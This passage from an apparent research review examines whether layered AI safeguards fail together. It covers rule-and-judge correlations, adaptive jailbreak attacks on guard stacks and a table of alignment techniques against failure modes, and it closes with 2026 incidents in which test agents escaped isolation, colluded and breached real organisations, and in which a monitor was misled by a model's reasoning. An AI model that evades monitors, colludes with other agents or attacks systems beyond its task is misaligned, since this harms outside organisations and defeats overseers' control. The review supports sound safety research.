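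Yang does not conclude that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the new verdicts, but after analysing an older set, Yang set a criterion for independence. The odds that a judge misses an action should differ by no more than a factor of two between the actions that the rules miss and those they catch. None of the four pairs met this criterion after Yang corrected for running several tests, and three of them had too few misses to pass even if the layers had been perfectly independent. A looser test required only a correlation below 0.3. All four pairs passed it, but so did two judges that plainly tended to fail together, so Yang discarded the test, as the plan required.

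Two details of the study show how hard it is to specify the layers and the outcome in advance. A judge could answer "review", which sends the action to a human, and the GPT-5.5 judge did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Changing how reviews are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and the right way to count them depends on whether a human reviewer exists and does the job. In 50 of 112 batches, Yang requested one version of Opus but received an older one, and usually only a log of each call showed the change.

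The near-independence of the rules may not hold in other settings. On a part of the collection that the rules were not written to cover, they missed 53% of harmful actions. On risky code collected by another research team, pairs of the rules and a judge were about halfway between independence and complete dependence. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the layers. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and the rules would then stop nothing that Opus missed. If Opus found such actions no easier to catch than the rest, the pair's joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to at least 10.5%.

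### Attacking the stack as a whole

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attacks that adapt to the safeguards. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current products. The comparisons between one layer and several are more useful. In each condition, the researchers tried 100 harmful requests three times each. Against the unprotected model, 74% of the 300 attempts succeeded. The success rate fell to 3% with a guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and answers, and to 65% with a safeguard that queries the model several times with slightly altered text and takes a vote. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference.

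All seven layers together, including the guard model, failed 2% of the time. The guard model alone failed 3% of the time, and the difference was too small to show anything about the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the other six layers together and four pairs of layers.

| Stack | Best layer alone | Every layer failed when attacked separately | Stack attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
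| Likelihood filter and anomaly test | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes of the model's activations | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and a prompt urging refusal | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly test and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six | 65% | 47% | 57% |

No pair did better than its better layer alone, so the benefit claim failed for these pairs. The six layers together did 7 percentage points better than the best single layer, a difference that could just about be due to chance in 300 attempts. The estimates in the third column come from testing layers separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed. These estimates are all more optimistic than the result of attacking the assembled stack.

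Much of the error comes from chance in the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model several times and found a correlation of 0.62 between the results of any two runs, because an attack that works on a request once may fail on it the next time. With a success rate of 74%, the formula for the joint miss rate gives

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67.

So two runs against a model with no safeguard should both succeed on about 67% of requests. A tester who labeled each run with the name of a safeguard would report that the pair had reduced successful attacks from 74% to 67%. The third column shows almost exactly this figure for three of the four pairs. Comparing separate attacks on two layers is therefore informative only if the tester knows how well two attacks on the unprotected model agree. None of the 21 possible pairs in this study clearly exceeded that level of agreement.

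The difficulty of the requests explained most of the association between safeguards other than the guard. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of that association. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, it removed only 34%, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for other systems.

Even the strong guard model's failure rate depended on the kind of attack. It was 3% against the first kind and 19% against a second kind that had about a thirtieth of the search budget. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap. Layers that stopped every conventional attack failed in 71% of cases against an attack aimed at the stack.

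### Errors that models share

Many safety layers are themselves language models, so it matters how often two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. Replacing a checking model with a more accurate one may therefore reduce the number of its mistakes while making the remaining ones more like those of the model it checks.

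Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, used a measure that accounts for right answers and the probabilities each model assigns. They found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper programs built specially for grading, and found that the two kinds of judge tended to make the same errors. This suggests that even checkers of different kinds may not differ enough to catch each other's errors, though disagreement among the human graders who supplied the right answers may explain some of the overlap.

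Adding more judges soon stops helping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which sounds modest. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With the same average correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 4.8. The formula applies to averaged votes, so it does not give the joint miss rate of a stack in which one alarm is enough. But it shows why unanimous approval by ten models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

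These correlations could reflect shared weaknesses or questions that are simply hard. In a self-published study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing the results of 395 models on 27,842 test items. The median agreement between two models was 0.498, on a scale where zero means no more overlap than their separate failure rates would produce by chance. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The median correlation that remained was −0.018, which is close to zero. In a fresh trial of ten models on 1,500 new items, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between model families.

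Explaining the joint miss rate does not lower it, so this result is not good news for anyone who stacks models. In the earlier Eckhardt-Lee example, no correlation would remain after Zinner's adjustment, but eight times as many attacks would still get through as would if the models' misses were independent.

Another problem is that the statistical model estimates an item's difficulty from how many models fail on it. If nearly all the models had the same blind spot, perhaps because they had learned from the same web pages, the affected items would simply appear difficult. Even if the adjustment shows that two models share few weaknesses beyond those common to most models, the common weaknesses may still be harmful. Zinner says that the result is not proof of independence. The effect of difficulty is also hard to measure. In Yang's attempt, it accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges'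 excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and on how reviews were counted.

Zinner's study is most persuasive where its results contradicted its own prediction that giving models different sources of evidence would separate their failures more than replacing one model with another would. Two trials clearly showed the opposite, with differences of −0.460 and −0.150 and confidence intervals well away from zero. This suggests that developers should choose models by the measured overlap in their failures rather than just buy from several companies, since groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the companies that made them. However, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough results in common to compare, and the published data do not allow others to redo the full analysis from the original answers.

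Whatever the cause, for a developer who wants one model to check another, the share of the first model's mistakes that the checker misses matters more than the checker's average accuracy. The evidence is partly indirect, because most of these studies test whether two models fail at the same task. A checker sees the other model's work, and spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it. Yang's judges are the closest comparison, since they do the job of a safety layer, but even they judge actions that someone else wrote. If the result carries over, a crude set of rules could work better alongside a model than a second model with a much lower overall miss rate.

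Difficulty also does not account for the risk that every model receives the same misleading input. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often. This deliberate stress test did not measure how common such inputs are in ordinary use. But several layers in an AI system often read the same text, which can cause them to fail together.

### When one safeguard changes another

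All the calculations so far assume that each layer's miss rate stays fixed when other layers are added or removed. Changes inside a model can make that assumption false. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. For each of several kinds of request, such as harmful, deceptive or sexual ones, they compared a model's activations on matched prompts that tend to produce refusal or compliance. They found the main directions in which the activations differed, erased them, and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed.

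Erasing the directions for one kind of request often changed the model's response to other kinds about as much as its response to that kind. The effects were also lopsided. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, interfering with the response to deceptive requests had broad effects, while interfering with the response to sexual ones had more local effects. A developer who fixes one kind of refusal could therefore loosen another, and testing how the first affects the second would not reveal the reverse effect. However, erasing directions is cruder than any safeguard a developer would install, and the study measured the model's preferences, not how many attacks succeeded.

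An earlier study found similar problems with changes that developers do make. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined methods for editing what a model knows, making it forget dangerous material, and compressing it so that it needs less computing power. Compression made the other changes work less well, and it was especially hard to make a compressed model forget. The order of the changes also made a substantial difference. A claim about such a combination would therefore have to state the order as well as the layers.

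Layers outside a model can also affect one another. In a separate trial, Zhou and colleagues left SAFESHIELD's output check unchanged but stopped giving it the documents that the answer relied on. Its share of correct decisions fell from 96% to 69.5%, mostly because it began blocking good answers. The HarmBench results are more puzzling. The bare model withheld the harmful content for 84.2% of requests, but the figure was 71.8% with the classifier and retrieval stage added and both checks off. The two stages may have made the model more compliant. However, the number of successful attacks, the researchers' other measure, hardly changed (63 and 66), so the difference may come from the scoring.

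The clearest interaction in these experiments affected honest users. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless requests to their seven safeguards. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one. That is fewer than the 81 expected if the safeguards were independent, because they tended to refuse the same requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or how the model answers, so the others were no longer working on the system they had been tested on. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

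## Expert analysis of shared causes of failure

Experiments can only test existing layers against failures that people can safely cause. They cannot test a model far more capable than its testers, or a safety technique that no developer has yet built into a leading model. Experts have to reason about these cases instead, by asking what would make each layer fail and whether the same cause would make the others fail too.

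### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai's calculation with ten techniques showed how much layering depends on techniques failing independently. They also analyzed whether methods of aligning AI share causes of failure. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes. They ran no experiments but argued, for each of the 49 combinations, whether the failure mode applies.

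Human-feedback training steers a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In AI-feedback training, another AI rates the answers using written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge and rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters those patterns. Scientist AI, like the Predictor described earlier, would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on their combined results, and repeats.

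The failure modes are:

- *Safety tax*: developers will not or cannot pay what the technique costs, for example in lost performance.
- *Capability*: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- *Deception*: models start early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate to undermine the checks on them.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
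- *Evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- *Generalisation*: a model extends its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the published table, a cross means the failure mode affects the technique, a tick means it does not, and a question mark means the answer is unclear. Daggers mark cells that the paper's own text contradicts.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
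|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ?† | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓† | ✓† | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Techniques affected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

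Human-feedback training, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback share five failure modes. If a developer stacks these three techniques, all three may fail under any of those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment on techniques that need few extra resources. In it, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that human-feedback training, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could jointly fail to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

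The arguments behind the cells vary in strength. Human feedback gets a tick for collusion on grounds that are hard to dispute, since the ratings come from many people and the model has no second AI to collude with. AI feedback gets a cross for emergent misalignment by analogy with human feedback. The original experiments mostly used OpenAI's models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trained those models with AI feedback. Dung and Mai reason that both kinds of feedback change a model through the same algorithm and so probably share the weakness.

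They conclude that relying only on the three cheap techniques is very risky. They recommend research on how models generalise, and on combining debate with representation engineering if the two are compatible. They also favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure modes, but suggest public funding because they expect companies to avoid the cost. More generally, they would often prioritise research on a technique that fails more often but independently of the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. For example, Yang's crude rules added more to a stack of AI judges than another judge did.

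### Where the text and the table disagree

Dung and Mai's table gives iterated amplification ticks for deception and collusion. But they write that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both, and in their discussion they name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that escape deception. For Scientist AI, they call capability a failure mode in the text but put a question mark in the table. Their October 2025 preprint contains the same contradictions, so these were not introduced in preparing the published version.

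These cells affect the recommendations. In the published table, iterated amplification is among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, tied with representation engineering. If the text is right, it has four, twice as many as representation engineering. Scientist AI and representation engineering would then be the only pair with no failure mode in common, but Dung and Mai say it would take substantial research to learn whether Scientist AI works with today's methods at all.

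The discussion also describes representation engineering as not prone to dangerous generalisation, but the table and the detailed analysis both list this as one of its failure modes. The description looks like a mistake, because the discussion later describes all but one of the techniques as prone to it. The case for pairing representation engineering with debate is sound whether or not it is a mistake.

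### From a cell to a prediction

"Non-negligible" has no number attached, so a cross is hard to refute. A technique could keep its cross whether it failed once in a hundred trials or every time. Comparing a technique that has a tick with one that has a cross under the same condition is more useful. Under emergent misalignment, debate has a cross and representation engineering has a tick, which implies that representation engineering should catch most of what debate misses.

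To test this, a researcher could fine-tune a debate-trained model on insecure code, collect 200 questions to which it gives harmful answers, and ask them again with representation engineering applied. The researcher might predict at most 40 harmful answers, a conditional miss rate of 20%, and allow for chance by counting only a result above 50 as a refutation. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher should also repeat the questions without representation engineering. If that run produced 60 harmful answers and the run with representation engineering produced 40, the researcher could credit the method with removing only about 20 harmful answers, not 160.

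In the deception condition the roles are reversed. A tester would build a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be in training, apply representation engineering, and collect the cases in which it still misbehaves. Few of these cases should remain after debate training. The evidence for this prediction is weaker, because it comes from proofs that honest debaters win under idealised assumptions. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained by debate. If the prediction failed, a defender could say that the debate training had not worked, so the tester should first check that honest debaters usually win on questions with known answers. The table marks both techniques with crosses for dangerous generalisation, so it gives no reason to expect a low conditional miss rate in either direction.

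The table also has no probabilities or weights, and without them a count of shared failure modes can mislead. Suppose one pair of techniques shares five conditions, each with a 1% chance of arising, while another pair shares a single condition with a 30% chance. If the conditions never coincide and always defeat both techniques, the first pair fails 5% of the time and the second 30%, although the second has fewer shared crosses. A shared cross also doesn't mean that two techniques fail on the same cases. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, several programs contained the cosine mistake but seldom failed together because of it. Safety tax is a different kind of problem, because it can keep a technique out of the stack altogether.

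Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory and their list of failure modes as incomplete. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so readers can learn little from the table about most of the layers around a product such as GPT-6 Astra. The table also reflects the judgement of only two people. Asking several experts to fill in the 49 cells separately would at least show how far they agree.

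### How chemical plants give credit to a layer

Process engineers have made this kind of judgement routine. Chemical companies developed *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) in the 1990s, and its first textbook appeared in 2001. For one accident scenario, an analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed and compares the result with a target.

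Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, illustrates the method with a petrol tank that ships fill about 50 times a year. If staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 operations, this happens 0.25 times a year. A high-level alarm is assigned a failure probability of 0.1 at best, which would cut overflows from this cause to one in 40 years. Adding a separate automatic shut-off that failed once in 100 demands would cut them further, to one in 4,000 years. But the alarm relies on the tank's ordinary gauge, so if the accident starts with a stuck gauge, the alarm fails too and can't be counted as protection.

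Primatech, a process safety consultancy, makes the general point that a safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another. For example, a user's approval of an AI agent's actions would not count in the scenario with the supposed security consultant.

Primatech's minimum criteria are that a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) add that the plant must maintain the layer well enough to achieve its claimed failure probability, validate that probability, and keep records for audit. Bridges and Dowell were among the originators of LOPA (layer of protection analysis).

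| Layer | Probability of failure when needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the ordinary gauge | 0.1 at best | The gauge did not start the accident |
| One relief valve | 0.01 | Nothing can block its line |
| One relief valve with a shut-off valve in its line | 0.1 | Applies until the site proves better |
| Two full-size relief valves | 0.001 | Both protect the whole system |
| A second operator from the same team | No credit | A team counts once per scenario |

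The third row comes from plant data. Relief valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but staff had left a nearby shut-off valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. A site that wants more credit has to install something more reliable than a tag or prove, by independent audit, that the shut-off valve is closed less than 0.5% of the time. The rule is that a layer includes everything that could disable it, so an AI monitor's miss rate would also have to include the times when it had crashed or nobody read its alerts.

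Bridges and colleagues say that if the layers are not independent, engineers cannot use LOPA and need a more detailed method, such as a fault tree. They have seen organisations split one shutdown system into two on paper to get a better figure, ignoring the controller that both halves share. They also complain that many users pick values from a list without validating them or maintaining the equipment. But a plant's own records can show that a LOPA credit is wrong. If inspectors keep finding a valve jammed, the plant can no longer claim a failure probability of 0.01 for it, even if a textbook gives that value.

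AI developers could borrow the practice of giving a layer modest credit until an audit justifies more, though they would have to repeat the audit whenever they changed the model. As with LOPA, they would also depend on experts to think of the right scenario. Bridges and colleagues write that before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, most analysts would have expected spilled petrol to burn in a pool. Few would have foreseen explosions on that scale, and analysts would have dismissed some layers that engineers now consider necessary as overkill.

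### An adversary who combines weaknesses

An attacker, unlike a physical hazard such as petrol, looks for the cases in which every layer fails. Suppose a filter misses requests in a rare language and a monitor misses requests written as poetry. If each kind makes up 10% of ordinary attacks and the two are unrelated, both layers miss 1% of those attacks. But an attacker who knows both weaknesses can write a poem in the rare language and, unless one trick interferes with the other, get past both layers every time. The zero correlation measured on ordinary attacks would not reveal this risk.

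Yang accepts this limit and says a developer cannot rely on the near-independence of the rules and a judge to protect against an attack aimed at the cases both miss. Someone who controls the text of an action can also use it to mislead the judge.

The objection also applies to the pair of techniques that looks best in Dung and Mai's table. Debate is vulnerable to collusion, and representation engineering is vulnerable to deception. If a model only colludes or only deceives, the technique that isn't vulnerable to that behaviour should help. But a model that hides its aims and also colludes with its debating opponent might defeat both. Dung and Mai include adversarial behaviour by models among their failure modes, but their method takes failure modes one at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two coincide. Testers would need to add a trial with a model that both deceives and colludes.

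The best reply is that shared causes matter even more when there is an adversary. An attacker needs only one trick to defeat layers that all have the same weakness, but otherwise must find each layer's weakness and then a case that contains them all. Such a case may not exist, as in the Littlewood-Miller example. Searching also takes time and attempts, which may raise an alert.

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) develops a theory of layering that accounts for the defender's budget and the number, skill and diversity of attackers. One of its reasons for optimism is that the number of defences needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers. For example, if each layer stops nine attackers in ten, a defender facing ten times as many attackers needs only one more layer to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently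 and that attackers do not share what they learn.

The reply is convincing when attackers have limited skill and few attempts, but less so when the attacker is an AI system that can search faster than anyone can respond. It also doesn't justify relying on correlations measured on ordinary cases. A worst-case claim still needs a trial in which attackers target the whole stack, and an analysis of causes can help decide which combinations they should try first.

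### When another layer is a poor investment

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, asks when a defender would do better to concentrate resources on fewer layers. He grants that returns to any one defence usually diminish, and that a layer too weak to stop an attack may still delay or reveal it. But he gives several conditions under which layering may be a mistake.

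Layered defenses can fail because the layers fail together, like alarms, cameras and digital locks on a single power supply. They can also fail because the attacker is strong enough to pass any number of weak layers with little extra effort. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs, he argues, will stop government hackers who can exploit software flaws unknown to defenders, so one highly secure layer would be better. The better purchase depends on which attackers it must stop. Suppose a budget buys either ten weak layers that fail independently or one strong layer. If ordinary attackers get past each weak layer half the time, the ten together let through about 0.1% of attacks, compared with 1% for the strong layer. If experts get past each weak layer 90% of the time and the strong one 5% of the time, the ten weak layers let through 35% of attacks, seven times as many as the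 strong layer.

Delaney also argues that a team with only one researcher may achieve more by working on a single layer, because when little work has been done, each extra bit of effort can achieve more than the last. One defence may also be far more cost-effective than the others. He suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment than combining masks, distancing and lockdowns. He adds that each extra layer makes the whole system harder to reason about and creates interactions that an attacker can exploit.

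To support a claim that a superintelligent system is aligned, Delaney would prefer one strong argument with easily checked steps to many weaker ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find and might contain an unnoticed flaw. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can provide the extremely high level of safety that catastrophic risks require, so they want several techniques that fail for different reasons. The choice between these strategies depends on how reliable a single layer can be against the attacker in question, which neither work estimates.

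## Records of failures in working systems

Choosing between several weak layers and one strong one requires knowing how often layers fail in service and how often they fail together. Experts can only estimate these rates, but records from working systems document actual failures. The records are most useful when they include small failures as well as disasters, as the nuclear industry's have long done.

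### How the nuclear industry counts shared failures

Nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators, and engineers need to know how often one cause disables the spares along with the rest. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* explains that such events are too rare for any one country's plants to produce enough of them to study. Several countries therefore began pooling their records in 1994. The agency, part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the project in 1997, and its ninth phase runs to December 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025). The project shares its lessons publicly, but its public reports do not aim to give direct access to the raw records, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2013) on centrifugal pumps.

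The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own database of common-cause failures with Idaho National Laboratory. An event must meet four criteria to count. First, two or more components must have failed, deteriorated, or had a defect that would have made them fail when needed. Second, these problems must have occurred close enough together in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. Third, they must share a cause and a *coupling factor*, something that exposed several components to that cause, such as a common design or the same maintenance crew. Fourth, the fault must lie within the components themselves. A pump that stops because it lost power does not count, since analysts model power loss separately.

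Staff find these events by searching two industry collections of equipment failures and the reports that plant operators file with the regulator. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the 2020 update used only the most recent 15 years of data so that the results would reflect recent performance. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives the resulting estimates. For components with few records, Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* gives general starting values that analysts can adjust to fit those records.

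Suppose the records for pairs of diesel generators contain 190 events in which one generator failed and five in which both did. The *alpha factor* for double failures is the share of events that involved both generators, or 5/195 = 2.6%. The β in the beta-factor model is the share of failed generators that failed in a joint event. Ten of the 200 failed generators did, so β is 5%. With this β, if each generator fails once in 100 demands, both will fail together about once in 1,700 demands, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

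Five events are a small basis for this estimate. A true average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 such events could have produced five by chance, which puts β between roughly 2% and 11%. The estimate also depends on judgement, because analysts may count an event as a fraction of a joint failure if one generator failed while the other was overheating but still running.

For similar machines working side by side, engineers usually set β between about 1% and 10%, and many use 10% as a cautious default if they have no records. IEC 61508, the international standard on electronic safety systems, uses a checklist to assign values of 0.5% to 5% for logic controllers and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Fitting the beta-factor formula to the joint miss rate of Yang's AI judges Haiku and Opus gives a much higher β, about 47%.

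Calculating β required data on the 190 single failures. Plants know about these because they test their generators on a schedule and record every failed test, even when nothing bad happened. A list of accidents would contain only the five joint failures, making it look as if generators always failed in pairs.

### One wave at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan cut every power line into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Twelve diesel generators started as intended, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site.

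The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for waves of about six metres. The four worst-hit reactors stood on ground ten metres above the sea, and the water rose well above that level. Most of the generators and many of the switchboards that distributed their power were in basements. The flood also reached the batteries that were supposed to run instruments and valves if the generators failed, and it wrecked the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Reactor 3's batteries survived the flood but ran down over the next two days. Fuel melted in three of the four reactors.

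| Source of power | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Outside power lines | The earthquake cut them |
| Water-cooled generators | The flood disabled them |
| Air-cooled generators for Reactors 2 and 4 | They stayed dry, but their switchboards flooded |
| Batteries | Those of Reactors 1 and 2 flooded, and those of Reactor 3 ran down |
| Air-cooled generator for Reactor 6 | It kept working |

The generators for Reactors 2 and 4 had a different cooling system and stood in a different building, so they were nominally diverse, but they still depended on switchboards in the path of the water. The last generator in the table stood on higher ground and had working switchboards, and operators used it to cool Reactors 5 and 6.

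Nobody could have predicted this from records of generator tests, because staff run the tests on dry floors. Even if β was 5% in ordinary service, it was close to 100% once the basements had flooded. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose its power at least that often, however many generators it keeps in the basement. Analysts therefore have to estimate such hazards separately. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves at the site could reach 15.7 metres, but by 2011 the company had not built defences against them.

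### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI developers have nothing like the nuclear databases, but two of them published detailed accounts after the incidents of summer 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure what the models could do. The remaining safeguards were the models' training, the isolation of each agent from the internet and from other agents, and monitoring by security staff.

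Isolation failed because all the agents could use one internal service that supplied their software. They used it to exchange messages and to get onto the internet, so one shared component let them past two barriers. The models' training also failed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

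The monitoring worked better than the staff's response to its alerts. On 27 June a tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity in its systems.

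The incident was large because the agents cooperated. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Lohn's optimistic calculation about layered defences assumed that attackers do not share what they learn, but these agents did so within hours. They also had a common motive for cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

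### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in exercises built by an outside evaluator, Irregular, which had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet.

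| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Layers off or missing | Product safeguards | Product safeguards and live monitoring |
| Layers that failed | Isolation, model training, response to early alerts | Isolation and, to varying degrees, model training |
| What caught it | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI alert | Anthropic's searches of old transcripts |
| Likely shared cause | One internal service open to every agent | One false belief that the tests were offline |

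The models differed in how they behaved when they met real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, while reasoning that everything around it was simulated. The public registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, so an outside layer caught part of this attack. An unreleased research model broke into its target, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task, but never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the systems it had found.

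A single false belief weakened several layers in these incidents. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the exercises were sealed off, so neither was watching for contact with the internet. Anthropic also ran the models without their product safeguards, which it says is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, which made it easier for the models to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The assumption about wave height at Fukushima similarly weakened the protection provided by the generators, switchboards and batteries.

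Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations while the same evaluator, Irregular, was testing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular said that these were not sandbox escapes. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had made a configuration error, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). In the NRC's terms, the configuration error would be the cause and Irregular the coupling factor that exposed three companies to it.

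This is the clearest candidate for a common cause in the summer's incidents, but its effect has not yet been measured. A firm that tests models for several leading developers will turn up in many incidents even if its environments are no worse than anyone else's. Settling the question would require knowing how many comparable exercises each evaluator ran. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts from many sources and found no other incident as severe, which suggests the fault was not everywhere. But Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, so Irregular cannot account for all the incidents.

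### Replaying an incident through other layers

A developer can learn more from an incident by running the recorded actions through safeguards that were off at the time. Anthropic did this for its first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers look for misuse, its auto-mode classifier blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, and an offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. The table shows the share of turns or actions that each safeguard flagged.

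| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | Flagged, but probably only because the model admitted harm | About 50% |

The cyber classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since one flagged turn is enough. But they also flag the opening instructions of almost any hacking exercise, which is why Anthropic turns them off for these tests. This result therefore does not show that they can distinguish an attack on a real company from a legitimate exercise.

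The two other safeguards did badly on different incidents, as a developer would hope with two layers, but three incidents are far too few to establish a pattern. The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is also worrying because the same mistaken argument defeated both the model's training and the monitor. The model's reasoning kept repeating that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%.

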